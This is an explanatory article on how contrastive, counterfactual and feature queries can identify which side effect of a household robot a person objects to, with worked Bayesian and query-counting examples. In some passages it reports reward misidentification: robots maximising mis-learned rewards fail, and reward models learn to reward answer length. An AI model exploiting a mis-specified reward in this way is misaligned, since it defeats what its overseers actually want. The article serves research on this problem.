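# Contrastive and counterfactual questions that show which feature a person objects to

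## Why disapproval alone does not show what a person objects to

Contrastive and counterfactual questions help identify which part of a situation a person dislikes. A contrastive question shows someone two scenes or behaviors that differ in a known way and asks which one they prefer. A counterfactual question changes one thing about a real event and asks for a reaction to the altered version. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use both to teach machines from human reactions, because a plain "no" could refer to anything in view at the time.

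The machine in these studies is usually an agent, a program or robot that picks actions to reach a goal. Its designers express the goal as a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize.

### Side effects and learned penalties

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, and going around the vase takes longer, so the robot will probably knock it over.

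The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could cause many other accidents, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls. Nobody can list every such accident in advance. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem: designers have to specify what the agent should not do as well as what it should.

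One way out is to charge the agent for change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

total reward = task reward − weight × (distance between the present state and a baseline state)

where the baseline might be the room as it was at the start. The weight lets the agent tell a broken vase from a broken egg. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, whereas the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not. What the formula lacks is any term for whether somebody minds. In a toy sushi restaurant that the same researchers simulated in 2018, an agent that paid for every irreversible departure from the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt before the hungry customer at the end could eat it. They cured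 that fault with a better baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. The general difficulty remains, though. Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent has no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and a measure of distance cannot pick such effects out.

Researchers therefore turned to learned penalties, which are inferred from human feedback and discourage an agent from making changes people dislike. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, built one for a simulated vase world. The floor is a grid, and each square is described by its position, whether it holds a vase and whether it has carpet. Breaking a vase on carpet counts as mild harm and breaking one on hard floor as severe harm, but the robot doesn't know this at the start. It collects feedback on a selection of actions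 and labels each one harmless, mild or severe. A classifier then extends the labels to squares that no question covered. When the robot plans its route, it adds a penalty of 0, 5 or 10, depending on the label, to the usual penalty of 1 per move.

The classifier has to infer what the labelled squares have in common, and a learned penalty can go wrong at this step.

### Features that always occur together

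A feature is a describable property of a scene or action, such as being broken, red, or near the laptop. The target feature is the one the person objects to. A spurious correlate is a feature that appeared with the target feature in the examples but does not matter to the person.

Suppose a household robot breaks a red vase on each of two trips, and its owner rates the damage at 4 out of 10 both times. On a third trip it crosses an empty room, and she rates that at 0. The learner has one weight for "broken" and one for "red", and it computes the penalty for a scene by adding the weights of the features present. A weight of 4 on broken and 0 on red reproduces all three ratings, but so does 0 on broken and 4 on red, or 2 on each. Because the two features were either both present or both absent on every trip, the ratings determine only that their weights add up to 4, not how that total is divided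 between them. Rating more broken red vases the same way would only give the learner the same equation again.

Rival penalties that fit the same ratings can make a robot act differently in a new scene. A robot whose penalty depends only on "red" will steer round a red cushion but drive straight through a white vase, even though its penalty fitted every rating its owner gave.

Such a gap can go unnoticed in a test environment. In the vase world of Anand and Saisubramanian, some squares have neither vase nor carpet, some have a vase on hard floor and some have a vase on carpet, but none has carpet without a vase. No amount of feedback from that world could show whether a person minds the robot crossing bare carpet. The gap does no harm there because the robot never meets bare carpet, but a real house has plenty of it.

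In work on language models, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalises the distinction by defining a feature as spurious if the expected reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are held fixed. The definition assumes that no feature simply duplicates another across the examples. The red vases break that assumption, because colour never varies in the examples while breakage stays the same. A one-feature contrast, which is a pair of scenes that differ in only one feature, supplies the missing variation.

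*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with simulated robots. Reward models (programs that learn to give higher scores to preferred behaviour) were trained on 52,326 computer-generated preferences for each of three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. The models ranked 93 to 98% of unseen pairs correctly, but robots that maximised their scores succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for robots with the true reward. The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. This happened because the spoon approached from the front in most of the examples, where a signed gap between spoon and mouth shrinks just as the distance does, but the signed gap keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

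The problem persists in language models. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) still lists as a problem the rewarding of attributes that predict people's choices without tracking quality. For example, people often prefer longer answers, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for length while they trained a small language model. The answers got shorter, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. A run without the length penalty showed neither the added confidence nor the drop in accuracy. Removing one suspect feature from the reward had shifted the pressure onto another. The same researchers reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than shifted it to another feature.

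### Four forms of question

If more reactions of the same kind do not help, the learner needs a different kind. Most methods in this field draw on four kinds of reaction.

Approval is the simplest form of feedback. The learner shows the person one scene or action, and the person approves or disapproves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) helps to explain why this reveals so little. It treats every reaction as a choice from a set of options, and a punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. The learner sees what the robot did but not what the person expected. If an owner frowns at a broken red vase, she may have expected the same vase intact, and then the only difference is the breakage. Or she may have expected the robot to stay out of the room, and then she could also be objecting to its noise, its muddy wheels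 or its nearness to the furniture. Anand and Saisubramanian include a richer version in which the person also grades the harm as mild or severe. The robot then learns how strongly she objects, but it still has to work out which feature she objects to.

A comparison query shows a person two behaviours and asks which they prefer. The learner can then discard any reward that ranks the two the other way round. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid with a rug, where a person compares a path over the rug with a path round it. The answer eliminates every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the value of reaching the goal, since both paths end there. A comparison gives information only about the features in which the two behaviours differ, and if they differ in five features, the answer reflects all five together.

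A comparison query that does not let the person answer "no difference" can also record disapproval that the person never felt. In the ranking format of Anand and Saisubramanian, the person picks the safer of two actions, and picks at random when both are equally safe. The robot still marks the other action as unacceptable.

A feature query asks whether a feature matters or which feature decided an answer, as in "May I move the rug?" or "Was it the colour you disliked?" *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), describes an early agent that asked people which features it could alter. Asking directly saves the agent from inferring the feature from scenes, but the agent and the person must describe the world using the same features. A robot whose only words are "vase" and "carpet", for example, cannot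 ask about an heirloom. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider finding descriptions that people can interpret a largely open problem.

The remaining form is a request for a demonstration, in which the person shows the agent how to behave. Jeon and colleagues treat this too as a choice, made from all the paths the person might have shown, so one demonstration rules out more rewards than one comparison does. In the rug example, it eliminates the rewards that favour the rug, favour dirtying it or count the goal as bad. But as with approval, the learner does not see the alternatives, and it has to assume that the person considered them and chose well. If it assumes the wrong set of alternatives, it may infer the wrong reward.

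These forms also differ in the effort they require, from a quick yes or no to a demonstration that takes skill and time. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that any feedback may arrive late or reflect the person's own biases. Anand and Saisubramanian assign each form a level of effort and a probability that the person will answer, and their robot keeps asking until the total effort reaches a set limit.

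### Answers that are only mostly right

People misjudge, lose patience and press the wrong button, so a learner cannot treat each answer as a fact. The usual remedy is a formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to all of these kinds of feedback. For a comparison between behaviours A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards that the person's real preferences assign to the two behaviours, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person's answers follow those preferences.

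Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β R(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B)))), so the rewards affect the probability only through their difference. Take β = 1. If A is better than B by 1, the person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and contradicts her own preference about once in four answers. If A is better by 3, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.050), or 95%, and she contradicts it about once in twenty. With β = 0 she answers at random however much the options differ, and as β grows without limit her error rate approaches zero.

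Since β multiplies the difference, a gap of 1 with β = 3 also yields 95%. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a person who cares a little and answers carefully from one who cares a lot and answers carelessly. The learner has to assume a value of β, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is particularly harmful. The arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the true β is 1 and the gap is 3, so the person mistakenly picks the option she likes less about once in 20 answers. A learner that assumes β = 3 puts the chance of that mistake at roughly 1 in 8,000, so when it happens, the learner will sooner revise its estimate of what she wants than treat the answer as a mistake.

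Repeating a question reduces this sort of noise. If a person picks the better option 73% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of nine answers is right about 93% of the time. But repetition doesn't help separate features that occur together. Suppose one explanation is that the person objects to breakage, and another is that she objects to the colour red. Under either explanation, the gap between an empty room and a room with a broken red vase is 3, so she should prefer the empty room with 95% probability. When she does, the learner multiplies the likelihood of both explanations by 0.95. If they started out equally likely, they are still equally likely after a thousand answers.

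Breaking that tie requires a better question, and researchers have tried several. In Anand and Saisubramanian's vase world, a program supplied the feedback, and they left studies with real users to future work. The cases that follow differ in whether real people answered, who chose the contrast, and what the person had to answer.

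## The broken vase, worked through one feature at a time

In an invented case, a household robot tidies the living room while the owner works upstairs. She comes down to find a red vase broken by the door on a wet floor, and she disapproves. Earlier in the week, she had seen an unbroken blue vase on its shelf and a dry floor in the same room, and had not minded. The two scenes differ in four features (the vase's colour, its location, the breakage and the wet floor), and any of them could be the target feature. To find out which, the learner can change one feature at a time in either scene and ask her about the result.

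### Taking a feature away and putting one in

In a removal test, the learner changes one feature of the scene she disliked, such as by showing her the red vase by the door on the wet floor, but whole. If she no longer objects, breakage was needed for the objection. In an addition test, the learner changes one feature of the scene she accepted, such as by showing her the blue vase on its shelf above a dry floor, but broken. If she objects, breakage is enough on its own. Each of the four features allows both tests, which makes eight contrasts. To run the addition test for red, the learner shows her a whole red vase on its shelf above a dry floor. If she doesn't object, red alone does not upset her, though it could still matter in combination with another feature.

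The same pair of tests appears in work on explaining the decisions of AI models. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) defines a feature as necessary if removing it changes the decision, and as sufficient if introducing it does.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" have looser meanings that would mislead the learner here. In logic, if breakage is necessary for the objection, then the objection is sufficient for breakage, because whenever she objects, something is broken. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this reversal fails for causes, and her objecting does not break vases. It also describes a probabilistic version, which measures how sufficient x is for y by the share of x cases that are also y, and how necessary x is for y by the share of y cases that are also x. All four features occurred together in the owner's two scenes,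 so each gets a perfect score on both measures. Only an edited scene can separate them.

The two tests for breakage can come out in four ways:

| Whole vase, other three faults left in | Broken vase, nothing else wrong | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| No objection | Objects | Breakage is needed and enough |
| Objects | Objects | Breakage is enough, but something else upsets her too |
| No objection | No objection | Breakage counts only together with another fault |
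| Objects | No objection | Breakage is neither needed nor enough |

A learner that ran only removal tests would get the second row wrong. If the owner minds both broken vases and wet floors, they will still object when only the vase is mended or only the floor is dried, so no single feature is necessary for the objection. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that necessary reasons do not always exist, so it also looks for absent features whose presence would change the outcome.

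The last row usually means that she doesn't object to the breakage, but it can mislead. Suppose she minds broken pieces by the door, where people walk barefoot, and separately minds a wet floor. She objects to the whole vase because the floor is still wet, and she accepts the broken vase because it is out of the way on its shelf. Neither test reveals that breakage matters to her.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) sets a stricter test of sufficiency, in which a feature is sufficient only if holding it fixed gives the same outcome however all the others vary. Testing the broken vase this way takes eight scenes, one for each combination of colour, position and floor. Fewer scenes are needed if extra faults never make her more forgiving. If she objects to the broken vase with nothing else wrong, she also objects to the other seven broken-vase scenes,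 since each has the same fault and more. If she accepts the whole vase with all three other faults, she accepts every scene with a whole vase. Those two answers, if they are correct, settle all sixteen scenes.

### What one answer is worth

Suppose exactly one of the four features is the target, each has a 25% chance of being it, and the owner answers correctly 90% of the time. A flat 90% is simpler than the noisy-choice formula, in which her reliability depends on how strongly she minds. The learner shows her the unbroken red vase by the door on the wet floor, and she says she has no objection.

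If breakage is the target, that is the correct answer, and she gives it with probability 0.9. If the target is one of the other three, the correct answer was "I still object", and she says otherwise only by mistake, with probability 0.1. The learner multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the chance of the answer it received:

- breakage: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- colour, position and wet floor: 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 each, 0.075 together

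These add up to 0.300, and breakage accounts for 0.225 of that, or 75%. Now the learner shows her the broken blue vase on its shelf, and she objects. If this answer is independent of the last one, the same step gives 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 for breakage and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for the rest. The probability that she objects to the breakage rises to 0.675 / 0.700, or 96%.

The arithmetic is quicker in odds. The odds for breakage start at 1 to 3, and each favourable answer multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, giving 9 to 3 and then 81 to 3. A third favourable answer would bring the probability to 99.6%. An unfavourable answer divides the odds by 9, so one of each leaves the learner where it began. If she had still objected to the unbroken vase at the start, the probability of breakage would have fallen to under 4%, but the other three features would have remained equally likely, at 32% each.

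### Asking the same person again

The step from 75% to 96% holds only if the error in the second answer is independent of the error in the first. Work on noisy search often assumes this. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), for example, treats each reply to a repeated question as an independent draw. But a real owner may remember her first answer and stick to it, or mistake a shadow for a crack both times because she is looking at the same picture.

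Suppose that she repeats her earlier answer half the time and judges afresh the other half. If breakage is the target, a second favourable answer now has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If it is not, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The second answer then raises the probability that breakage is the target from 75% to only 84%, and if she always repeats herself, the second answer adds nothing. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, call errors persistent when the same question always gets the same reply, and note that repeating the question cannot remove them.

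Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time on pairs that divided them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that more than 400 participants changed their response to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when some differences favored one patient and some favored the other. A one-feature contrast involves no such trade-off, so 90% is probably a cautious figure for a clear picture of a vase, although neither study involved a mess made by a robot. Both studies also measured consistency rather than accuracy,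 so an owner who misread the same picture the same way every time would score 100%.

Repeated answers carry some new information. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had participants judge three times whether pairs of photographs showed the same face. Combining one person's three judgements gave better results than a single judgement, which could not happen if people always repeated their first answer. Combining judgements from different people helped more. Spreading the repeats over three weeks added nothing for faces, whereas an earlier experiment on general-knowledge guesses had found a larger gain after a three-week wait. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, attribute that larger gain to the guesses being more independent. Their own replication found that averaging one person's two guesses helped both immediately and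 after three weeks.

Asking other people doesn't help with the vase, though. Whether two photographs show the same person has one right answer, but here the learner wants to know what the owner objects to, and her neighbours may feel differently about wet floors. The learner does better to ask the owner a different question. A removal test and an addition test use different pictures to test the same candidate feature, so a shadow that fooled the owner in one is unlikely to fool her in the other. Angluin and colleagues likewise say that a learner facing persistent errors has to rely on groups of related questions.

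### Counting the questions

Now suppose the robot also left a lamp on, a rug crooked, a window open and a chair out of place, so the learner has eight candidates, and again exactly one of them is the target. The learner can fix one fault at a time, undoing each fix before trying the next, until the objection disappears. If the answers are perfect, this takes about 4.4 questions on average and at most seven, since after seven failures only one candidate remains.

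Halving is faster and never takes more than three questions. The learner first corrects four of the eight faults at once. If she stops objecting, the target is among those four, and otherwise it is among the other four. The second question narrows the remaining four to two, and the third narrows the two to one.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) generalizes both counts. A learner tries to identify an unknown set, which for the vase is all the scenes the owner objects to. In a membership query, the learner presents one item and is told whether it belongs to the set. If no question can rule out more than one of N candidates, the learner may need N − 1 questions. Angluin proves this by imagining an opponent who always gives the answer that eliminates the fewest candidates. If every question can rule out half the remaining candidates, the learner needs at most the base-2 logarithm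 of N, rounded up, which is three questions for eight candidates. Angluin proves this second count for a more informative kind of question, in which the learner proposes a whole rule and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. Membership queries are enough to halve the candidates for the vase because one scene can combine several features.

Halving the candidates also gets more information from answers that are sometimes wrong. With four candidates and answers that are right 90% of the time, a question that changes one feature removes 0.41 bits of uncertainty on average, while a question that changes two removes 0.53. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

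A halving question changes several features at once, so it is no longer a one-feature contrast, and the search relies heavily on the person objecting to only one feature. Suppose the owner minds both the breakage and the wet floor. The learner mends the vase, puts it back on its shelf, makes it blue and turns off the lamp, all in one edit. She still objects because the floor is wet, so the learner rules out all four features, including breakage. Two more questions lead it to the wet floor, and from then on the robot mops the floor but keeps breaking vases. The learner could catch this mistake with a removal test, asking about a scene where the floor is dry and everything else is as it was. She would still object, and the learner would know that it had wrongly ruled something out. A cautious learner should therefore plan on four questions for eight candidates.

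A wrong answer does similar damage, because it permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If each answer is 80% reliable, all three are right only 51% of the time. A majority vote protects against this too. Out of five independent answers, the chance that exactly three are right is 20%, exactly four 41%, and all five 33%, so the majority is right 94% of the time. Three steps of five answers each then succeed 84% of the time, but they require fifteen answers about one vase, and it is unclear whether an owner would give that many. According to *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, such repetition multiplies the number of answers needed by a logarithmic factor compared with an error-free search.

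Stopping early reduces the number of answers needed. If the learner keeps asking until one reply leads the other by two, the result is again right 94% of the time, and each step takes just under three answers on average. Like the majority vote, this saving depends on the errors being independent.

### Faults that matter only together

So far each fault has counted, or not, by itself. Suppose instead that the owner objects only when the vase is both broken and valuable. To be sure of catching every such combination, the learner might have to ask about every possible scene. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n scenes, which is 16 for four features, 256 for eight and more than a million for twenty. Angluin shows that if a person objects to exactly one combination, the learner may need 2^n − 1 questions, because each "no objection" rules out only one possibility.

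Few owners would object to a broken red vase by the door on a wet floor but stop objecting once somebody also left the lamp on. If extra faults never remove an objection, the learner can use a much shorter procedure, which Angluin adapted from earlier work by Leslie Valiant. The learner starts from a scene the owner dislikes and repairs the faults one at a time, undoing a repair only if it makes her stop objecting.

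Suppose a person objects to a scene in which a vase is red, by the door, broken, on a wet floor, and valuable. The learner makes the vase blue, and she still objects, so it stays blue. The learner puts it back on its shelf, and she still objects, so it stays there. When the learner makes the vase whole, she is content, so the learner breaks it again. She still objects when the floor is dry, so it stays dry. She is content when a cheap vase replaces the valuable one, so the learner brings the valuable one back. The remaining scene has a valuable, broken vase and nothing else wrong. The learner has found this combination among 32 possible scenes with five questions, and for n features the procedure needs at most n questions.

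This method finds only one combination at a time. If she minds both breakage and wet floors, the learner mends the vase, and she still objects because of the water. The learner then leaves the vase whole and identifies only the wet floor as a problem. To find the rest, it needs another example of something she dislikes that its rule would allow. In Angluin's algorithm, the learner gets one by proposing its current rule and asking for a counterexample. For m combinations and n features, it needs at most m + 1 such proposals and m × n questions about single scenes. Angluin proves that if the person says only that the rule is wrong, without giving a counterexample, the worst-case number of questions is exponential again.

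No householder could check a complete rule about her own dislikes. Angluin doubts that experts could check such rules either, and suggests testing the rule on a random sample of cases that somebody has already labelled. In a house, the robot would probably find the counterexample by breaking the next vase on a dry floor.

The assumption that extra faults never help can fail in everyday cases. A vase in the dustbin is less objectionable if it is broken, and a wet floor is less objectionable if there is a mop beside it, because the floor has just been cleaned.

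### Contrasts that nobody can build cleanly

All these counts depend on the learner being able to change one feature and leave the rest alone, which fails for breakage and noise. The owner was upstairs and heard the crash. The learner can make noise without breakage by dropping a saucepan, and if she doesn't mind that, noise alone is not enough to cause her objection. But it can't break the vase without the crash. It could ask her to imagine that she had been out of the house, but that also changes whether she was home. The Bayesian update would not reveal the problem, because noise was not among the four candidates. Each time she accepts a whole vase, she also accepts a quiet afternoon, so the learner's confidence that she objects to breakage reaches 96% just as fast if she objected to the noise all along.

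Other features are linked by logic. A vase cannot stand by the door without leaving its shelf, so an objection to the move could concern either the blocked doorway or the bare shelf. If she is happy with the vase on the kitchen table, she was objecting to the blocked doorway. The water raises a similar problem because it needs a cause. In the removal test for breakage, the vase is whole but the floor is wet, and she may wonder where the water came from. If she supposes that the robot kicked over a bucket, she will object to an accident that the learner never meant to show her. A rainstorm and an open window would explain the water, but then the window has changed too.

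Colour is harder to test, because a side effect is a change, and a picture of a room suggests what the room looked like before. If the owner of a red vase sees it in blue, she may conclude that the robot painted it, which is damage. She might then say "I still object" because of the paint, and the learner would wrongly record that the vase's colour makes no difference to her. The question therefore has to include the vase's history: "Suppose the vase had always been blue. Would you still object?" The same applies to price. She has to imagine that the vase was always cheap, not that the robot replaced it with a cheap one.

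### Scenes that people cannot judge

A learner that builds its own scenes can build meaningless ones. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) gives the example of a program that learns to identify flower species from black-and-white images, with every pixel as a feature. An image of N by N pixels has 2^(N×N) possible versions, and the vast majority show no flower, so nobody could name the species.

The best-known failure of this kind is a 1992 experiment by Eric Baum and Kevin Lang, which *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes in full. The task was to tell two handwritten digits apart, for instance 4 and 7. The algorithm took an image of each and had to find where, in a series of blends from one to the other, the 4 stopped being a 4. In theory, a binary search would find that point, with a person naming each blend it showed them. Baum and Lang expected people to make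 too many mistakes that way, so they let them move through the blends with a mouse and click on the one at the edge of recognisability.

Three standard methods that learned from additional ordinary digits all beat the questioning algorithm, and so did placing the boundary halfway between the two images without asking any questions. The only method that did worse drew the boundary through the midpoint at a random angle. Baum and Lang concluded that the question was beyond human competence. Angluin and colleagues, who describe the task as classifying blurs midway between a 5 and a 7, report that people's answers were very inconsistent.

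Many researchers took this as proof that invented questions do not work in practice. Bary disagrees, arguing that finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task and that the algorithm had no extra ordinary examples to learn from. There are also theoretical reasons to invent questions. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, study the task of finding a straight boundary in a plane. A learner that must choose its questions from existing examples reduces its error only polynomially as the number of questions grows, while one that can invent them reduces it exponentially. It is still partly conjecture which other kinds of rule this holds for.

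A vase can have a chip, a hairline crack or a missing handle without being shattered. A learner that searched these cases for the exact point where the owner begins to mind would be repeating the digit experiment. Angluin and colleagues propose letting people answer "I don't know" and letting the final rule treat those cases either way. They reason that if the person cannot tell, it doesn't matter how the machine decides. That is reasonable for a smudge between two digits but less safe for a side effect. An owner who cannot make out what a picture shows may mind the real thing a great deal, so a robot should not take "I don't know" as permission.

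Another remedy is to stay close to real scenes. Bary studies questions that change just one feature of a real example, as one-feature contrasts do, and proves that under certain assumptions they make one class of rules feasible to learn when ordinary examples alone do not. In a 2015 test on judging the sentiment of tweets, asking people for roughly this kind of information gave better results from fewer examples. This strengthens the case for changing one feature at a time, since a halving question changes four and so describes a scene much further from any room the owner has seen. Even a single change can produce an odd scene, as the unexplained water does, but then she has only one oddity to make sense of.

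In 1988, Angluin wrote that a system asking doctors about tumours might struggle to produce a simulated X-ray with exactly the features it needs to ask about. She thought it might be more reasonable to ask about a whole class of cases, described in words. For the vase, the learner would ask the owner whether she minds broken vases, instead of showing her pictures.

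## Asking which features an agent may change

A robot can also ask in words before it does any damage. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which questions a robot should ask when it can ask only a few. These questions are feature queries, such as "May I move this box?"

### Free, locked and unknown features

The method describes the world as a list of features, such as the robot's position, whether each door is open, whether each carpet is clean and where each box stands. A state of the world gives every feature a value. The robot sorts the features into three groups. Free features are those it knows it may change, such as its own position, and locked features are those it knows it must never change, such as a priceless vase that its owner has warned it about. The rest are unknown, because nobody has told the robot whether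 it may change them. The owner considers every feature either free or locked, and the method assumes that what the robot already knows agrees with her view.

Until the owner says otherwise, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. It looks for the plan with the highest reward among those that never pass through a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Zhang and colleagues find this plan with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total under constraints. The program solves for the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state, and the safety rule sets that number to zero in the forbidden states. The rule also excludes temporary changes, such as opening a door that must stay shut and then closing it.

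Such a plan may be slow, and the robot could find a faster one if it knew which of the unknown features it was allowed to change. Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown feature as unbearably tedious for the user.

### Finding the features worth asking about

In the running example, a robot has to cross an office and turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a clean carpet. If the carpet is locked, the next best route is to move a box and open a door. If that box is locked too, the robot can move a second box and open the same door. If both boxes are locked, it can walk around them and open the door. The office also contains a third box and another closed door, which are no use on any good route.

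The robot finds the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first plans as if it may change every unknown feature, and finds the carpet route. It then treats the carpet as locked and plans again, which brings in the first box and the door. It keeps locking combinations of the features it has found until no new ones turn up. Each resulting plan is the best one for some possible set of answers, and the features those plans change, here the carpet, two boxes and one door, are the relevant ones. The owner may care a lot about the third box, but the robot won't touch it whatever she says, so it has no reason to ask.

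Four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan only five times. For example, the carpet route remains the best however many boxes and doors are locked, because it doesn't touch them. In the worst case, though, the number of plans doubles with each additional relevant feature.

### Choosing a question by its worst-case regret

Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt its owner once, with a question about at most k features, and she gives a verdict on each. To choose among the possible questions, they use regret, which is how much better the robot would have done with a different question of the same size. Write Q for the features the robot asks about, F for the unknown features that the owner would in fact allow it to change, and u(Q, F) for the value of the best plan that changes only known free features and features in both Q and F. Then

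maximum regret of Q = the largest value of u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F), over every other question Q′ and every possible F

The robot asks the question whose maximum regret is smallest. This is the minimax-regret rule.

For a small example, take a robot that has to carry laundry to the cellar. The only route it knows to be safe takes 10 minutes. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the rug, open the cellar door or move a box that stands behind the door. Crossing the rug would cut the trip to 6 minutes. Opening the door and edging around the box would take 7 minutes, and opening the door and moving the box would take only 2. With k = 1, the cases that matter are these:

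| Question | If only the rug may change | If only the door may change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the rug? | 6 minutes, regret 0 | 10 minutes, regret 3 | 3 |
| May I open the door? | 10 minutes, regret 4 | 7 minutes, regret 0 | 4 |
| May I move the box? | 10 minutes, regret 4 | 10 minutes, regret 3 | 4 |

The robot asks about the rug. The 2-minute route gives the robot no reason to prefer any question, because that route needs two permissions and the robot can get only one.

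With k = 2, the robot asks about the door and the box, and not about the rug, which was the best single question. Its worst case is then an owner who would have allowed only the rug, which gives a regret of 4 minutes. If it asks about the rug and the door, the worst case is an owner who would have allowed the door and the box but not the rug. The robot then takes 7 minutes when it could have taken 2, a regret of 5. Asking about the rug and the box gives a regret of 8. A robot therefore can't rely on starting with its best single question and adding to it.

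Maximin, a more pessimistic rule, picks the question with the best worst outcome. It can't choose between the questions here, because the worst outcome of each is a refusal followed by the 10-minute route. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier had already compared the two rules on a related problem, in which an agent asks about the size of its rewards, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). The plans that minimised maximum regret came much closer to the best achievable result than the maximin plans did.

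Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is. If the robot had good reason to think that its owner was 90% likely to allow the door and 10% likely to allow the rug, asking about the door would save 2.7 minutes on average and asking about the rug only 0.4, but a robot using minimax regret would still ask about the rug.

### Testing the questions

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on a simulated floor of 6 by 6 squares, with the robot in one corner and a switch in the opposite one. They scattered ten clean carpets at random and penalized the robot for crossing bare squares, so it generally preferred to walk on carpet. Each carpet was a separate unknown feature. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed one safe route. They ran 1,500 trials, each with a new layout.

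They scored questions on a scale from 0, for the question with the smallest possible maximum regret, to 1, for a question that gives the robot no useful information. The questions their method chose always scored 0, as did those found by a brute-force search through every possible question about relevant features. Brute force became slow as k grew, and they show its computing time only up to k = 3. Their method saves time by skipping questions that are provably no better than ones it has already checked.

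The other methods compared were random questions about relevant features, random questions about any unknown features, no question at all, and a greedy method that starts with the features changed by the most valuable plan and adds more until it reaches k. The greedy method often found the best question when k was small. When k was close to the number of relevant features, nearly any question about them was good enough. The choice of question mattered most in between, especially with ten relevant features and k = 4, where there are 210 possible questions. The team also scored the questions by average regret, assuming a probability that the user would permit each change. Their method did better than the greedy one on this measure too, except when permission was very unlikely or almost certain.

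These results show that the method finds the right question by its own standard, but not that the method helps people. The score covers every answer an owner could give, so the evaluation didn't require anyone to answer the questions.

### What the method takes for granted

Like any robot that asks feature queries, this one needs a correct and complete list of features that its owner understands. The owner's verdict on one feature also can't depend on the state of another. Zhang and colleagues mention an owner who doesn't mind the inside doors being open as long as the outside door stays shut, which a yes or no about each door can't express. They sketch an extension for changes that are acceptable if the robot undoes them in time. In the office, the robot could then ask whether it may leave the door open or only pass through it. The greedy method used both its questions on the door. The minimax-regret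 method asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step and knowing about the carpet was more useful.

The answers also have to be true, because the robot treats a "yes" as a fact and has nothing like the rationality parameter to allow for mistakes. If an owner would forbid half of the features and answers correctly nine times out of ten, each "yes" she gives has a 90% chance of being right. A plan that relies on three such answers has a 27% chance of changing something she wanted left alone.

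A verdict also doesn't show how much the owner minds. She may mind a scuffed rug only slightly, and gladly accept it to save an hour, but once she has said no, the robot will always take the long way round. A learned penalty could weigh the rug against the hour. The strict rule does limit the harm from a badly chosen question. Because the robot's actual plan changes only features known to be free to change, such a question can make the route slower but not unsafe, provided that the answers and the list are right.

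### When the robot has no safe plan at all

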